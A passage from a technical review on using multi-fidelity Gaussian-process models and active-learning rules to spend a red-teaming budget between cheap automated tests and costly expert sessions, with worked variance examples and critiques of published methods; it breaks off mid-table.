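$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_n[T,\, f_s(x)]^2}{\mathrm{Var}_n[f_s(x)] + \sigma_s^2}.$$

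The numerator is large when the tested value and $T$ rise and fall together. The noise variance $\sigma_s^2$ in the denominator makes the fraction smaller for an unreliable test. For a map, the tester calculates the fraction for $T = f_H(x')$ at every input $x'$ and averages the results.

In each round, the testing team fits the two-source model to all the results so far, calculates the expected fall for each candidate test, divides it by the test's cost, and runs the test with the highest score. The team then adds the result to the data and repeats the process until the money runs out. Each candidate pairs one kind of input with one source, so a campaign covering 16 types of harm in seven languages has 112 kinds of input and, with two sources, 224 candidates. Stroh and colleagues had inputs that vary continuously, so they scored a grid of candidates and then searched around the best point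 on it. While scoring, they held the model's parameters at their most probable values.

### Twelve cheap batches, then an expert

Suppose a campaign tests a single kind of input to estimate $f_H$ there. As before, $f_L$ has a variance of 1, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta$ has a variance of 0.36, so $f_H$ has a prior variance of $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. A cheap batch is a fixed number of automated attempts whose average has a noise variance of 0.25. An expert session has a noise variance of 1, well above the 0.1 in the earlier examples, and costs 100 times as much as a cheap batch.

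The first cheap batch would reduce the variance of $f_H$ by $0.8^2/(1+0.25) = 0.512$, and an expert session would reduce it by $1^2/(1+1) = 0.5$. A single expert session is so noisy that, at the start, it would reduce the variance slightly less than a cheap batch, even before dividing by cost.

After $n$ cheap batches, the variance of $f_L$ is $1/(1+4n)$ and the variance of $f_H$ is

$$V_n = 0.36 + \frac{0.64}{1+4n}.$$

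Another cheap batch then removes $V_n - V_{n+1}$, while an expert session removes $V_n^2/(V_n+1)$.

| Cheap batches so far | Variance of $f_H$ | Fall from another cheap batch | Fall from an expert session | Expert fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.00500 |
| 1 | 0.488 | 0.0569 | 0.160 | 0.00160 |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.0116 | 0.119 | 0.00119 |
| 11 | 0.374 | 0.00116 | 0.102 | 0.00102 |
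| 12 | 0.373 | 0.00099 | 0.101 | 0.00101 |

A cheap batch costs one unit, so its score equals the amount by which it reduces the variance. It scores higher than an expert session until the tester has bought 12 cheap batches, after which the expert session scores slightly higher. If an expert session costs only ten times as much as a cheap batch, its scores are ten times higher, and it overtakes the cheap batch after three batches (0.0119 against 0.0116). Cheap batches alone cannot bring the variance below 0.36, however much the tester spends on them.

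Twelve batches and one session cost 112 units and leave a variance of 0.272. Spending all 112 units on batches would leave 0.361, and a session on its own would leave 0.5. The exact number of batches hardly matters, since a session leaves 0.290 with three batches and 0.267 with 45. When automated tests are this cheap, running plenty of them everywhere and carefully choosing only the expensive tests works nearly as well as carefully choosing both. Sahli Costabal and colleagues did this with their heart simulations, assuming that the low-fidelity simulations took little enough computing to run as needed.

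With fixed parameters and normal noise, the variances don't depend on the results, so the tester could plan every test and its fidelity in advance. Choosing tests one at a time helps only if the results change the estimated parameters, or if the uncertainty in the quantity of interest depends on the results, as it does for a failure probability.

### From one input to a hundred

With many inputs, the budget split depends heavily on how the discrepancy behaves. Suppose there are 100 kinds of input, each with the numbers above, the budget is 1,000 units (enough for ten expert sessions), and the goal is a map.

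Suppose first that the inputs are unrelated, so testing one gives no information about the others. The one-input calculation then applies to each input separately, and a cheap batch scores higher than an expert session until the thirteenth purchase. The budget runs out after ten batches per input, so the rule never selects an expert session. This is correct under the assumptions, because a session could improve only one of the map's 100 entries.

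Suppose instead that the discrepancy is the same at every input, while the automated scores at different inputs are still unrelated. After one automated batch at every input, an expert session at any input would reduce the variance by 0.160 there and by $0.36^2/1.488 = 0.087$ at each of the other 99 inputs. The total reduction is 8.8, or 0.088 per unit of cost, compared with 0.057 for a second automated batch. So the tester should call in an expert after spending only 100 units.

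The automated tests cost and predict exactly the same in both cases. Only the smoothness of the discrepancy differs, and a small pilot may well estimate that badly. If the fitted model wrongly treats the inputs as unrelated, the tester could spend everything on automated tests and never collect the expert results that would reveal the mistake. (A later section takes up rules that keep some money back for this reason.)

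### Results on simulators

Stroh and colleagues first tested their rule on a pair of one-input formulas, with the aim of finding the inputs at which the high-fidelity result exceeds a threshold. The high-fidelity formula equals twice the low-fidelity one minus a straight line, and each run of it uses four times as much of the budget. Every trial started with six low-fidelity runs and three high-fidelity ones, followed by an additional budget equivalent to nine high-fidelity runs. Over 60 repeats, the rule had a lower median error than a strategy that used only high-fidelity runs, while adding only low-fidelity runs did not significantly reduce the error. The rule selected between two and five additional high-fidelity runs in 51 of the 60 repeats, and never fewer than two. Earlier work recommended a fixed ratio of two low-fidelity runs to each high-fidelity one, which would have meant six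 additional high-fidelity runs, but the rule selected six in only one repeat.

Their next test, a vibrating system driven by random noise, is closer to red-teaming because the same input can give different results. It had ten levels of accuracy. They compared the rule with five strategies, each using only one of the five most accurate levels. Over 48 repeats, the rule was never far behind the best of them, and it beat them all once the total cost passed about 11.5 times that of a single run at the highest level. Coming close to the best fixed level at every budget is useful too, because a tester would not know beforehand which level that was.

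The most realistic case was a fire in a storage building, simulated on grids of four sizes. A run took 69 minutes on the coarsest grid and 49 hours on the finest. Stroh and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that smoke would cut visibility below five metres. They began with 130 runs, none of them on the finest grid, and then used the rule to choose further runs that took as much computing time as 24 of the finest runs. This brought the total to the equivalent of about 34 of the finest runs. They did this with four different sets of starting runs. Their reference estimate came from 150 of the finest runs at randomly drawn conditions, which took about ten months of computing. Three of the four initial estimates were incompatible with the reference, and the estimates tended to move towards it as they added runs.

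Part of the saving from 150 to 34 comes from fitting a model at all, because the reference used no emulator. The fire study also did not compare the rule with any other way of allocating the same 34, so it cannot show how much the rule itself saved. The evidence for the rule comes from the two smaller tests. In all three studies, the cost of every run was known exactly.

### Shortcuts that assume no noise

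Averaging the remaining variance over a whole map for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Heo and Sung compare it with three quicker scores. Averaging took them several minutes per choice, and the other scores took a few seconds. The difference matters when a simulation takes five minutes, but hardly matters when the next test may take a day of an expert's time.

One of the quick scores divides the variance of each source's own result by its cost. Heo and Sung warn that this score may keep selecting the cheap source merely because its outputs are on a larger scale. This could easily happen in a red-teaming campaign that records automated results as percentages and expert ratings from 0 to 4.

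Another score splits the variance of $f_H$ into parts due to the cheap source and to the link between the sources, and divides each part by the cost of a run at that level. For the linear model these parts are $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_L)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$. The cost of an expensive run includes a cheap run at the same input, which the method's design requires. In the one-input example, using this score would lead to 45 cheap batches before the first expert session, compared with 12 under the full rule. The score assumes that the next cheap run will remove the entire cheap part of the variance, which is correct for a simulator that always returns the same output. But after 12 noisy batches, the cheap part is 0.0131, and one more batch would reduce it by only 0.001. The extra 33 batches would cost as much as a third of a session and do little harm here, but the error grows as automated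 tests become more expensive.

The remaining shortcut picks the input where $f_H$ is most uncertain, then uses the averaged variance only to choose the fidelity. Heo and Sung generally favour this shortcut and the split version.

### Planning a whole round

A developer usually books several experts for the same week, so it has to choose a group of tests before seeing any of their results. Researchers call this batch selection. Taking the ten highest-scoring candidates would be a mistake, because they are likely to resemble each other. In the one-input example with no automated tests, one expert session removes 0.5 from the variance and a second removes only 0.167 more, but a ranking that scores each candidate separately would count 0.5 for both.

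The usual remedy is to score the group as a whole by its mutual information with the quantity of interest. Mutual information measures how much learning one set of quantities reduces the uncertainty about another. For two jointly normal sets $A$ and $B$, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ and joint covariance matrix $\Sigma_{AB}$, it is

$$I(A;B) = \tfrac12 \log \frac{\det \Sigma_A\, \det \Sigma_B}{\det \Sigma_{AB}}.$$

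The information one test gives about one target is half the logarithm of the ratio of the target's variance before the test to its variance after. In the example, the first cheap batch gives 0.52 bits and an expert session gives 0.50. If the rule uses information instead of variance, the first expert session comes after 11 batches instead of 12. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls information-based scores the most active area of research in the related problem of searching for the best design.

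Checking every possible group is impractical when there are hundreds of candidates. In *Batch Multi-Fidelity Active Learning with Budget Constraints*, Li, Phillips and colleagues (2022) build the group greedily. At each step they add the test with the largest gain in mutual information per unit of cost, given the tests already in the group, until the budget for the round is spent. They prove that at each step before the budget limits the choice of tests, the group holds at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible group of the same cost. The proof treats a test that costs 100 units as 100 copies that cost one unit each and contribute a hundredth of the gain. The greedy method would buy all the copies one after another, so an older result about items of equal cost applies.

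Choosing the test that removes the most uncertainty per unit of cost can go wrong near the end of the budget. Suppose a round has 100 units, an expert session costs all of them and would remove 0.5 of the uncertainty, and the only useful automated test costs one unit and would remove 0.01. The automated test has the better ratio, but buying it makes the session unaffordable. Li and colleagues show that if the most expensive test costs a fraction $r$ of the budget, the guarantee shrinks to $(1-r)(1-1/e)$. This is 57% when sessions cost a tenth of the round's budget and 32% when they cost half. If the tester can overspend slightly to pay for the last test, the guarantee returns to the full 63% of what the original budget could buy.

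The proof also requires diminishing returns, meaning that a test never becomes more valuable because of the tests already in the group. Li and colleagues treat this as a standard property of mutual information, but *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that it can fail. For example, one toss of a fair coin gives no information about whether two tosses match, but it settles the question if the other toss is already known. The property holds if the test results are independent of each other once the target is known. Low-fidelity results generally don't meet this condition when the target is $f_H$, because they share variation in $f_L$ that $f_H$ does not fully determine.

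Like the two coins, two tests can be more informative together than their separate values suggest. Suppose inputs $x$ and $x'$ share the same discrepancy but have unrelated automated scores, and the target is $f_H(x)$. An automated batch at $x'$ alone doesn't reduce the variance of $f_H(x)$, while an expert session there reduces it by 0.065. After that session, an automated batch at $x'$ removes another 0.022, because it helps separate the discrepancy from the automated part of the expert's result. A greedy method that scores the two tests separately therefore undervalues the pair. A simple improvement is to score the pair as a candidate too. *Robust Active Learning for More Efficient and Reliable Paths to Optimal Design* (2026) does something like this in engineering design, scoring each input for a low-fidelity run, a high-fidelity run or both.

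In experiments on heat flow, fluid flow and structural design, Li and colleagues found that planning each of 25 successive rounds of tests as a group gave consistently lower errors than choosing tests one at a time on the same budget. Choosing one at a time uses every result immediately, but they explain that one new result barely changed the neural networks they used as emulators, so the next choice was often nearly a duplicate. A Gaussian process lowers its variance around a new test straight away, so the advantage of planning in groups would probably be smaller with one. Larger rounds also did better than smaller ones in their experiments, but that advantage might also be smaller with a Gaussian process.

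### Information about probabilities

Cutforth and colleagues adapt this greedy method to yes-or-no results, using the two-level probit model described earlier. They argue that measuring information about the hidden quantity $g_H$, as a direct adaptation would, wastes tests where the outcome is already nearly certain. If $g_H$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, failure probabilities within one standard deviation of the mean range from 31% to 69%. With a mean of $-3$ and the same standard deviation, they range from 0.02% to 0.6%. The hidden quantity is equally uncertain in both cases, but someone mapping failure probabilities has much more to learn in the first.

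They therefore propose a score called Bernoulli Parameter Mutual Information, which is meant to measure information about the probabilities themselves. (A Bernoulli parameter is the probability of a yes.) The exact distribution of $\Phi(g)$ is awkward to work with, so they replace the curve $\Phi$ by its tangent at the current mean $\mu$:

$$\Phi(g) \approx \Phi(\mu) + \phi(\mu)\,(g-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_p \approx D\,\Sigma_g\, D.$$

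Here $\phi$ is the slope of $\Phi$, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of these slopes, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the hidden quantities and the probabilities. The slope is 0.40 at a mean of 0 and 0.004 at $-3$, so the variances of the probabilities become tiny where the outcome is nearly certain. Cutforth and colleagues put $\Sigma_p$ into the formula for mutual information, and argue that the small slopes lead the method to choose tests closer to the boundary between likely and unlikely failure.

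The formula as written cannot have this effect. Multiplying by $D$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator inside the logarithm by the same factor, so the slopes cancel and the score equals the one based on hidden quantities. The two scores would also be equal without the tangent approximation, because any reversible change of scale leaves mutual information unchanged, and $\Phi$ is reversible. If the new score did better in practice, something other than the formula must explain it. The explanation could be the small constant that Gaussian process software often adds to the diagonal of a covariance matrix for numerical stability, which would dominate tiny variances and so discourage tests where the variance is tiny. It could also be the method's separate rule for repeating tests.

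The aim is still sensible, and variance achieves it where mutual information doesn't, because variance depends on the scale. Stroh and colleagues used the average variance of the failure probability as $U_n$ in both the vibration and the fire examples. A tester who wants an accurate map of failure probabilities could do the same with $f_H = \Phi(g_H)$. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) makes a separate case for choosing batches by predicted probabilities. But the average variance would be a poor choice for very serious failures. The difference between 0.02% and 0.6% is negligible on a map of probabilities, but it is a factor of 27, and the developer may need to know about it for some kinds of harm.

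Cutforth and colleagues tested their method on two synthetic problems with two input dimensions each, which they acknowledge is a limited set. A high-fidelity run used ten times as much of the budget as a low-fidelity one. Each trial began with 50 low-fidelity and 25 high-fidelity runs, followed by five rounds, each with a budget equal to 100 high-fidelity runs. Over 20 repeats, their method consistently predicted better than random choice, choosing the most uncertain points, or using the score based on hidden quantities.

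They also applied the method to their rocket combustor, where the two inputs gave the laser's position and a high-fidelity simulation took about 16 times as much compute as a low-fidelity one. The budget allowed three rounds, each worth 100 high-fidelity simulations, or 12,800 hours of GPU time. They had enough compute to run their method only once, and they compared it only with random choice, which they ran three times. Their method predicted ignition better. However, the 491 simulations used for scoring were concentrated in the region where ignition changes from unlikely to likely, which is also where their method had placed most of its runs. The random strategy alternated between low- and high-fidelity runs, so it spent about 94% of its budget on high-fidelity ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing better inputs from the benefit of a better mix of fidelities.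 A red-teaming campaign may also have only a few dozen expert sessions in total, whereas each round here was worth 100 high-fidelity runs.

### Repeating a test at one input

One yes-or-no result gives little information about a probability, so Cutforth and colleagues repeat each chosen test several times. The number of repeats needed to estimate a probability $p$ with a given standard error is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A standard error of ten percentage points requires 25 repeats if $p$ is 50% and about five if $p$ is 5%. Cutforth and colleagues set the number from the model's current prediction, up to a maximum $N_{\max}$, and shift the repeats slightly apart to avoid numerical problems. Their published formula looks like a misprint, because with $N_{\max} = 21$ it gives five repeats for an outcome that is certain and six for one that is completely uncertain. The formula $4(N_{\max}-1)\,p(1-p)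 + 1$ would match their description, giving one repeat for the certain outcome and 21 for the completely uncertain one.

Their score needs a separate rule for repeats because it treats a test as if it revealed the hidden quantity exactly, so a second test at the same input adds nothing. Ignoring noise also overstates the value of expert sessions. In the one-input example, an expert session without noise would remove the whole variance of 1 instead of 0.5, while a cheap batch without noise would remove 0.64 instead of 0.512.

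A score that includes the noise needs no special rule for repeats, because a repeat is just another candidate. At an input with no automated results, a second expert session removes 0.167 of variance, a third of what it would remove at a new and unrelated input. The tester would therefore spread sessions out at first and return to an input once a repeat there would remove more variance than a session at an untested one. With noise variances of 0.1 instead of 1, a repeat would remove only 0.043, against 0.909 at a new input, so there would be much less reason to go back. The choice between repeating and moving on depends on how much experts disagree.

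### Learning how the sources correlate

Stroh and colleagues concede that their rule does not direct any spending toward learning the model itself, in particular how the levels of fidelity correlate. The score treats the current estimate of $\rho$ as exact, so a test does not score higher for improving that estimate.

The omission can be large in a small campaign. With an expert noise variance of 1, a pilot of 30 pairs would estimate $\rho = 0.8$ with a standard error of about 0.21. At an input where the automated score is two standard deviations above average, this adds $2^2 \times 0.21^2$, or about 0.18, to the variance of $f_H$, and running more automated batches at that input cannot remove it. Including this variance would nearly double the value of an expert session after 12 automated batches, from 0.101 to about 0.20, and would move the first session earlier, to after nine batches.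 These figures still leave out the main benefit, which is that a better estimate of $\rho$ improves the predictions at every input. Sessions at inputs with unusually high or low automated scores improve the estimate most.

A fully Bayesian version would carry the uncertainty about $\rho$ through to the quantity of interest by averaging the score over all plausible parameter values. Stroh and colleagues think this would partly solve the problem, but they used fixed values because averaging would have taken much more computation. They consider the problem most important when runs are very expensive and the budget is very limited, as in their fire example. The same conditions would apply with expert red-teamers, and the extra computing would probably cost little next to a few expert sessions. With fixed values, the tester has to learn about $\rho$ by deliberately running paired tests, which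 the rule may rank low.

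## Searching for failures instead of estimating a rate

A developer who wants to fix a system needs examples of its failures, and even a very precise failure rate doesn't provide any. To aim a campaign at failures, the tester first has to say which inputs count as failing. Let the failure set be

$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : f_H(x) > a\},$$

the inputs where the expert result exceeds a threshold $a$. If a simulator always returns the same output, an input in this set fails every time. In red-teaming, $f_H(x)$ is usually the probability that a session finds a failure, so $a$ is a tolerance such as 5%, and most sessions inside the set may still find nothing.

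The tester might want to trace the boundary of this set, find one failure as soon as possible, or collect many different failures.

### How the aim changes the next test

Suppose experts grade severity from 0 to 4, the threshold is an average grade of 2, and the fitted model makes these predictions for four kinds of input that no expert has tried:

| Kind of input | Predicted grade | Standard deviation | Chance that the grade exceeds 2 | Expected feasibility |
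|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly weak | 3.5 | 0.3 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |
| Borderline | 2.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Little known | 0.9 | 1.1 | 16% | 1.01 |
| Clearly safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | nearly 0% | 0.00 |

Someone who needs one failure quickly should test the clearly weak input. Someone collecting different failures would start there too but then move to the borderline input, since finding the same failure again adds little. Someone tracing the boundary should choose the little-known input, which has the highest expected feasibility.

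Expected feasibility is a standard engineering score for this purpose. If $y$ is the expensive result minus the threshold, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(2\sigma - |y|,\, 0)\big].$$

It is high where the prediction is both uncertain and close to the threshold. We already know which side of the threshold the clearly safe input is on, even though it has the same standard deviation as the borderline one. A tester mapping severity everywhere would consider the two equally uncertain.

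### Tracing the boundary

*mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) uses expected feasibility to choose the input, then chooses the source. For each source, it calculates how much a run at that input would probably change the predictions for the expensive source, giving more weight to changes near the boundary, and divides the result by the cost of the run.

Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018), in *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*, choose the input and the source together, with a method called CLoVER. At each input, the model gives the probabilities $P_L$, $P_C$ and $P_U$ that the expensive result lies below, within or above a band around the threshold. The entropy

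$$\sum_{j \in \{L,\,C,\,U\}} P_j \log \frac{1}{P_j}$$

is zero when the model is certain and highest when all three are equally likely. Its average over all inputs is the contour entropy. CLoVER applies the information-per-cost rule with contour entropy as the measure of uncertainty.

On the same two-input formula, both methods needed about half the budget required when using the high-fidelity source alone. The formula had two low-fidelity approximations, which used a hundredth and a thousandth as much budget per run. CLoVER used a median budget equivalent to 18.1 high-fidelity runs, compared with 38.0 without the approximations. Both totals included a random starting set of ten high-fidelity runs, so the runs CLoVER chose used the equivalent of about 8 instead of 28. mfEGRA needed the equivalent of 26 high-fidelity runs instead of 48 to bring the median error in the failure probability below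 0.1%. On an acoustic horn with a low-fidelity model 40 times faster than the high-fidelity one, mfEGRA reduced the budget needed by 24% to 48%. The reduction was largest in the version where only 0.7% of conditions failed.

Both methods also run every cheap source at any input where they run the expensive one. This partly answers the complaint that the information-per-cost rule spends nothing on learning how the sources relate, because every expensive run adds paired results from the same input. However, both methods model the cheap result as the expensive result plus a discrepancy, with no slope to rescale it, so red-teamers would first have to put automated and expert scores on the same scale.

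*CAMERA* (Renganathan, Rao and Navon, 2022) gives a general method for extending a single-source score, such as expected feasibility, to several sources. For each possible result of a candidate run, the method finds the highest score that any input would then have for the expensive source. It averages these scores and divides the average by the cost of the run. As published, this formula favours cheap runs too strongly, because it divides the whole score, rather than the improvement in the score, by the cost. A run that revealed nothing would still be credited with the full current highest score. If an expert session cost 100 times as much as an automated batch, it would have to raise the expected highest score a hundredfold to beat a batch that revealed nothing. Subtracting the current highest score before dividing would fix this.

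CAMERA also assumes that runs have no noise, and neither of the other two methods was tested with noisy results. Finding a boundary takes many more runs when results are noisy. If the tolerated failure probability is 5%, the tester has to distinguish 4% from 6%, and getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes about 475 sessions at a single input. With a few dozen expert sessions, a tester could more realistically look for a boundary in severity grades, or for inputs where most sessions fail.

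### Collecting failures while experts work

Expert sessions can take days, and automated tests can run in the meantime. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) studies a similar problem. A slow query takes as long as $k$ fast ones, so the searcher makes $k$ fast queries while waiting for each slow result. The aim is to find as many members of a rare class as possible, counting only those the slow source confirms.

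The last expensive query should obviously go to the input most likely to be a positive. Earlier queries are harder to choose, because they also affect what the searcher knows later, and examining every possible sequence takes far too much computation. Nguyen and colleagues simplify the future. They assume that after the next query there will be one batch of cheap queries, followed by all the remaining expensive queries at once, on the most promising inputs. If $p_*$ is the lowest probability of a positive in that planned expensive batch, a cheap query at an input $x$ outside the batch is worth

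$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(P(x \text{ is positive} \mid \text{cheap result}) - p_*,\; 0\big)\big].$$

Suppose the weakest member of the batch has a probability $p_*$ of 0.3 of being a failure, and $x$ has a probability of 0.2. An automated evaluation of $x$ has a 25% chance of being positive, which would raise its probability to 0.6 and put it in the batch in place of the weakest member. The evaluation therefore adds $0.25 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.075$ failures found on average. If no automated result could bring $x$ into the batch, the evaluation adds nothing, however uncertain $x$ is.

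In searches for drug compounds, where about 0.5% of candidates were active, this method found 244 active compounds with 300 high-fidelity queries and two low-fidelity queries made while waiting for each high-fidelity result. A similar method that ignored the low-fidelity source found 218. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the low-fidelity source by altering the true labels so that 90% of its positives were correct, which is unusually accurate. When 70% were correct, the method found 226, compared with 213 without the low-fidelity source, and two simpler rules that used the source found only 200 and 207. It would be surprising if 70% of the failures in automated tests led to failures that experts confirmed. The simulated errors were also scattered at random, whereas automated tests may miss a whole style of attack.

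Each trial started with one known positive, so the experiments don't show how well the method finds a first failure. The method explored at the start and found fewer positives than one of the simpler rules during the first half of the search, which matters if a release date could end testing early. It also counts every positive input separately. A red-teaming version would need to count only new kinds of failure, or it could spend its budget on rewordings of one attack.

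Searching for failures has no guarantee like the 63% for greedy batch selection. Nguyen and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find any fixed fraction of the failures that the best possible search would find, even with a perfect cheap source.

### Finding failures of learned controllers

The closest precedent in safety testing is the search for failures in controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers call this falsification, because one failing input disproves the claim that the controller is safe. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) combines two or three simulators of different fidelity using the same linear model as Kennedy and O'Hagan, with a slope and a discrepancy.

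Each simulation gets a robustness score, the smallest margin by which the controller meets its requirements. A controller balancing a pole on a cart, for example, must keep the cart near the centre, its momentum below 1 and the pole within 9 degrees of vertical. A negative score means the controller failed, and a lower score means a worse failure. The method picks the input and simulator expected to give the most information per unit of computation about where the lowest score lies. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to search for the best or worst value of a function.

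The five systems were a cart and pole, a lunar lander, a car on a highway, a car merging into traffic and a car on a roundabout. The table shows results for searches of 200 runs each, using two simulators. The baseline is ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the best simulator alone. A failure counts as real if it also occurs on that simulator.

| System | Inputs varied | Cost of best simulator relative to cheap one | Share of runs on best simulator | Cost saved per real failure | Real failures found, relative to best simulator alone |
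|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 6 | 20.8 | 23% | 32% | 40% |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 4.5 | 27% | 65% | 124% |
| Highway | 9 | 14.5 | 11% | 26% | 23% |
| Merging | 9 | 2.6 | 8% | 58% | about 100% |
| Roundabout | 5 | 27.2 | 13% | 70% | 53% |

The last column is inferred from the others. On the highway, 200 runs of the two-simulator search used as much budget as 34 runs of the best simulator. Since the search used 26% less budget per failure, it would have found about 23% as many failures as the best simulator alone. This fits Shahrooei and colleagues' finding that the best simulator alone found more real failures in every system except the lander. The two-simulator search used less budget per failure, but in most systems it would need more than 200 runs to find as many.

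The published text gives the savings for merging as 2.7% with two simulators and 58% with three, but these figures must be swapped. The three-simulator search made half its runs on the best simulator and spent about 83% as much per run, so it could not have saved 58% per failure while finding fewer failures. With the figures corrected, adding a third, medium-fidelity simulator increased the savings for the cart and the lander (to 49.5% and 69%) and reduced them for the other three.

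Shahrooei and colleagues also compared their two-simulator search with two specialised searches that used only the best simulator. TuRBO-1 searches within a region that grows when the search succeeds and shrinks when it doesn't. πBO starts from an expert's guess about where failures lie, here the edges of the input ranges. The two-simulator search had a lower cost per failure than either in every system, but TuRBO-1 found the most failures in 200 runs for the cart, the highway and merging.

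The savings depend on how they measured cost. They multiplied the ratio of running times by the similarity of the simulators' outputs, so a fast simulator that behaved differently had a higher cost than its running time alone would give it. They also reran the failures from the lower-fidelity simulators on the best one to check which were real, apparently without counting the reruns in the cost. In red-teaming, having experts confirm automated findings could use a large part of the budget.

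In their earlier paper, *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri assumed that a run on the best simulator cost five times as much as a run on the cheap one. On three systems, their method made 10% to 24% fewer runs on the best simulator than ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which under that assumption reduces the total cost by 8% to 19%.

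### Language models are harder to search

The robustness score makes passing runs useful because a small margin suggests that a failure is nearby. A language model's refusal has no such margin. Experts or an AI judge can grade how close an attack came to succeeding, but their grades are opinions and may differ. The controller's score uses the same formula on every simulator, so the discrepancy between scores comes only from the simulators. In red-teaming, the discrepancy also includes disagreement between judges.

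A search can also be misled by errors in the score. When Shahrooei and colleagues searched using only the lower-fidelity simulators, a smaller share of the failures they found were real, even though a fixed formula computed the score. A search guided by an AI judge will probably turn up many replies that the judge has misgraded, because those replies are among the highest-scoring ones available.

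The inputs differ even more. A controller's input was a list of four to nine numbers, each with a fixed range, such as the starting speeds of nearby cars. Even with nine, Shahrooei and colleagues suspected that the model was losing accuracy. Prompts have no such ranges. A tester can list kinds of input and let the method rank them, but it cannot rank a kind of attack that nobody has listed, and inventing new attacks is one of the main reasons to hire experts. It would make sense to let experts choose freely in some sessions and then add what they find to the list. (A later section describes ProEval, which searches for failures among prompts directly.)

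A language model can also fail at an input in some sessions and not others, so one clean session is very weak evidence that it won't fail there. If it fails in 5% of sessions, a tester needs 14 sessions for an even chance of seeing a failure. By contrast, one clean run of a controller's simulation rules out a failure at that input on that simulator.

### A list of failures is not a failure rate

A campaign that searches for failures tests failure-prone inputs more often than users encounter them. In the earlier example, requests in a rare language made up 5% of use and failed in 40% of sessions, while ordinary requests failed in 1%, so the average failure rate was about 3%. If a search puts 90 of its 100 sessions into the rare language, about 36% of its sessions will fail, which is about twelve times the true average.

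Stopping early causes a similar error even at a single input. If each session has a 10% chance of failure and the team stops at the first failure, estimating the failure rate as one divided by the number of sessions gives 26% on average.

Importance sampling, the standard correction for uneven testing, weights each result by $\pi(x)/q(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the input's share of use and $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester selects it. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that under the ideal $q$ for estimating a failure probability, the tester selects only inputs that cause failures. Every test would then find a failure, and if the true failure rate were 0.1%, each failure would have a weight of 0.001.

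In the example, sessions in the rare language have a weight of 0.056 and ordinary sessions have a weight of 9.5. The weighted average is correct in expectation but a poor estimate. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten ordinary sessions produces a failure, which would make the estimate about 2%. One failure among them would add 9.5 percentage points. If the search had included no ordinary requests, reweighting could not recover their contribution to the failure rate.

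The weights also require a known chance of selecting each input, and a rule that always takes the highest-scoring candidate doesn't provide one. Renganathan and colleagues avoid this problem by using their search results only to fit the emulator. They then draw a fresh sample from a known distribution concentrated on the predicted failures, run it on the expensive simulator and weight those results. The estimate is unbiased even if the emulator is wrong, provided that every input that could fail has some chance of selection. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead average the emulator's predictions over inputs drawn in their natural proportions. This needs no further expensive runs, but it relies on the emulator being right about inputs that the search never tested. (A later section covers corrections for results collected adaptively.)

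## Using Gaussian processes on prompts and past models

A kernel can only compare inputs described by numbers or categories, but a red-teaming prompt is text. Researchers have dealt with this by sorting prompts into a grid, turning them into vectors, or recording how earlier models scored on them. Earlier models' scores have given the best estimates so far, but they only exist for prompts those models have answered.

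### Describing a prompt to a kernel

A grid might have types of harm as rows and styles of attack as columns. This suits expert sessions, because the tester can fix the row and column in advance, while the prompts don't exist until the expert writes them. A simple kernel for such a grid is

$$k(x,x') = a + b\,[\text{same harm}] + c\,[\text{same style}] + d\,[\text{same cell}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. It assumes that all sessions in a cell are alike, and that any two types of harm are as similar as any other two. With 16 types of harm and ten styles there are 160 cells, but the kernel has only four numbers to estimate.

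Suppose $a = d = 0.2$, $b = c = 0.3$, and an expert session has a noise variance of 1. One session then reduces the variance by 0.5 in its own cell, by 0.125 in each of the 24 cells that share its row or column, and by 0.02 in each of the other 135. The total reduction is 6.2, about twelve times what it would be if the cells were unrelated.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can use embeddings to compare prompts that nobody has sorted into categories. Using them in the kernel means assuming that prompts with similar meanings fail at similar rates, which is doubtful for red-teaming, because a small change of wording can decide whether a request gets past a safeguard. Conversely, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper benchmarks,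 that items that look diverse in embedding space may still test similar abilities. Embeddings also often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension would have far more parameters than a campaign has expert sessions.

The third description comes from *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on evaluating AI models with fewer tests. It needs the scores of $N$ earlier models on the same prompts, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Each prompt's features are its $N$ scores minus their average, divided by $\sqrt{N-1}$. The kernel is the dot product of two prompts' features, which equals the covariance of their scores across the earlier models. It has $N-1$ dimensions, one fewer than the number of earlier models, because each prompt's features add up to zero. The method assumes that the new model comes from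 the same population as the earlier ones.

This made-up example uses three earlier models, four prompts and a noise variance of 0.1. The last two columns give the new model's predicted chance of failure.

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Before any test | After the new model fails on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | pass | pass | 33% | 85% |
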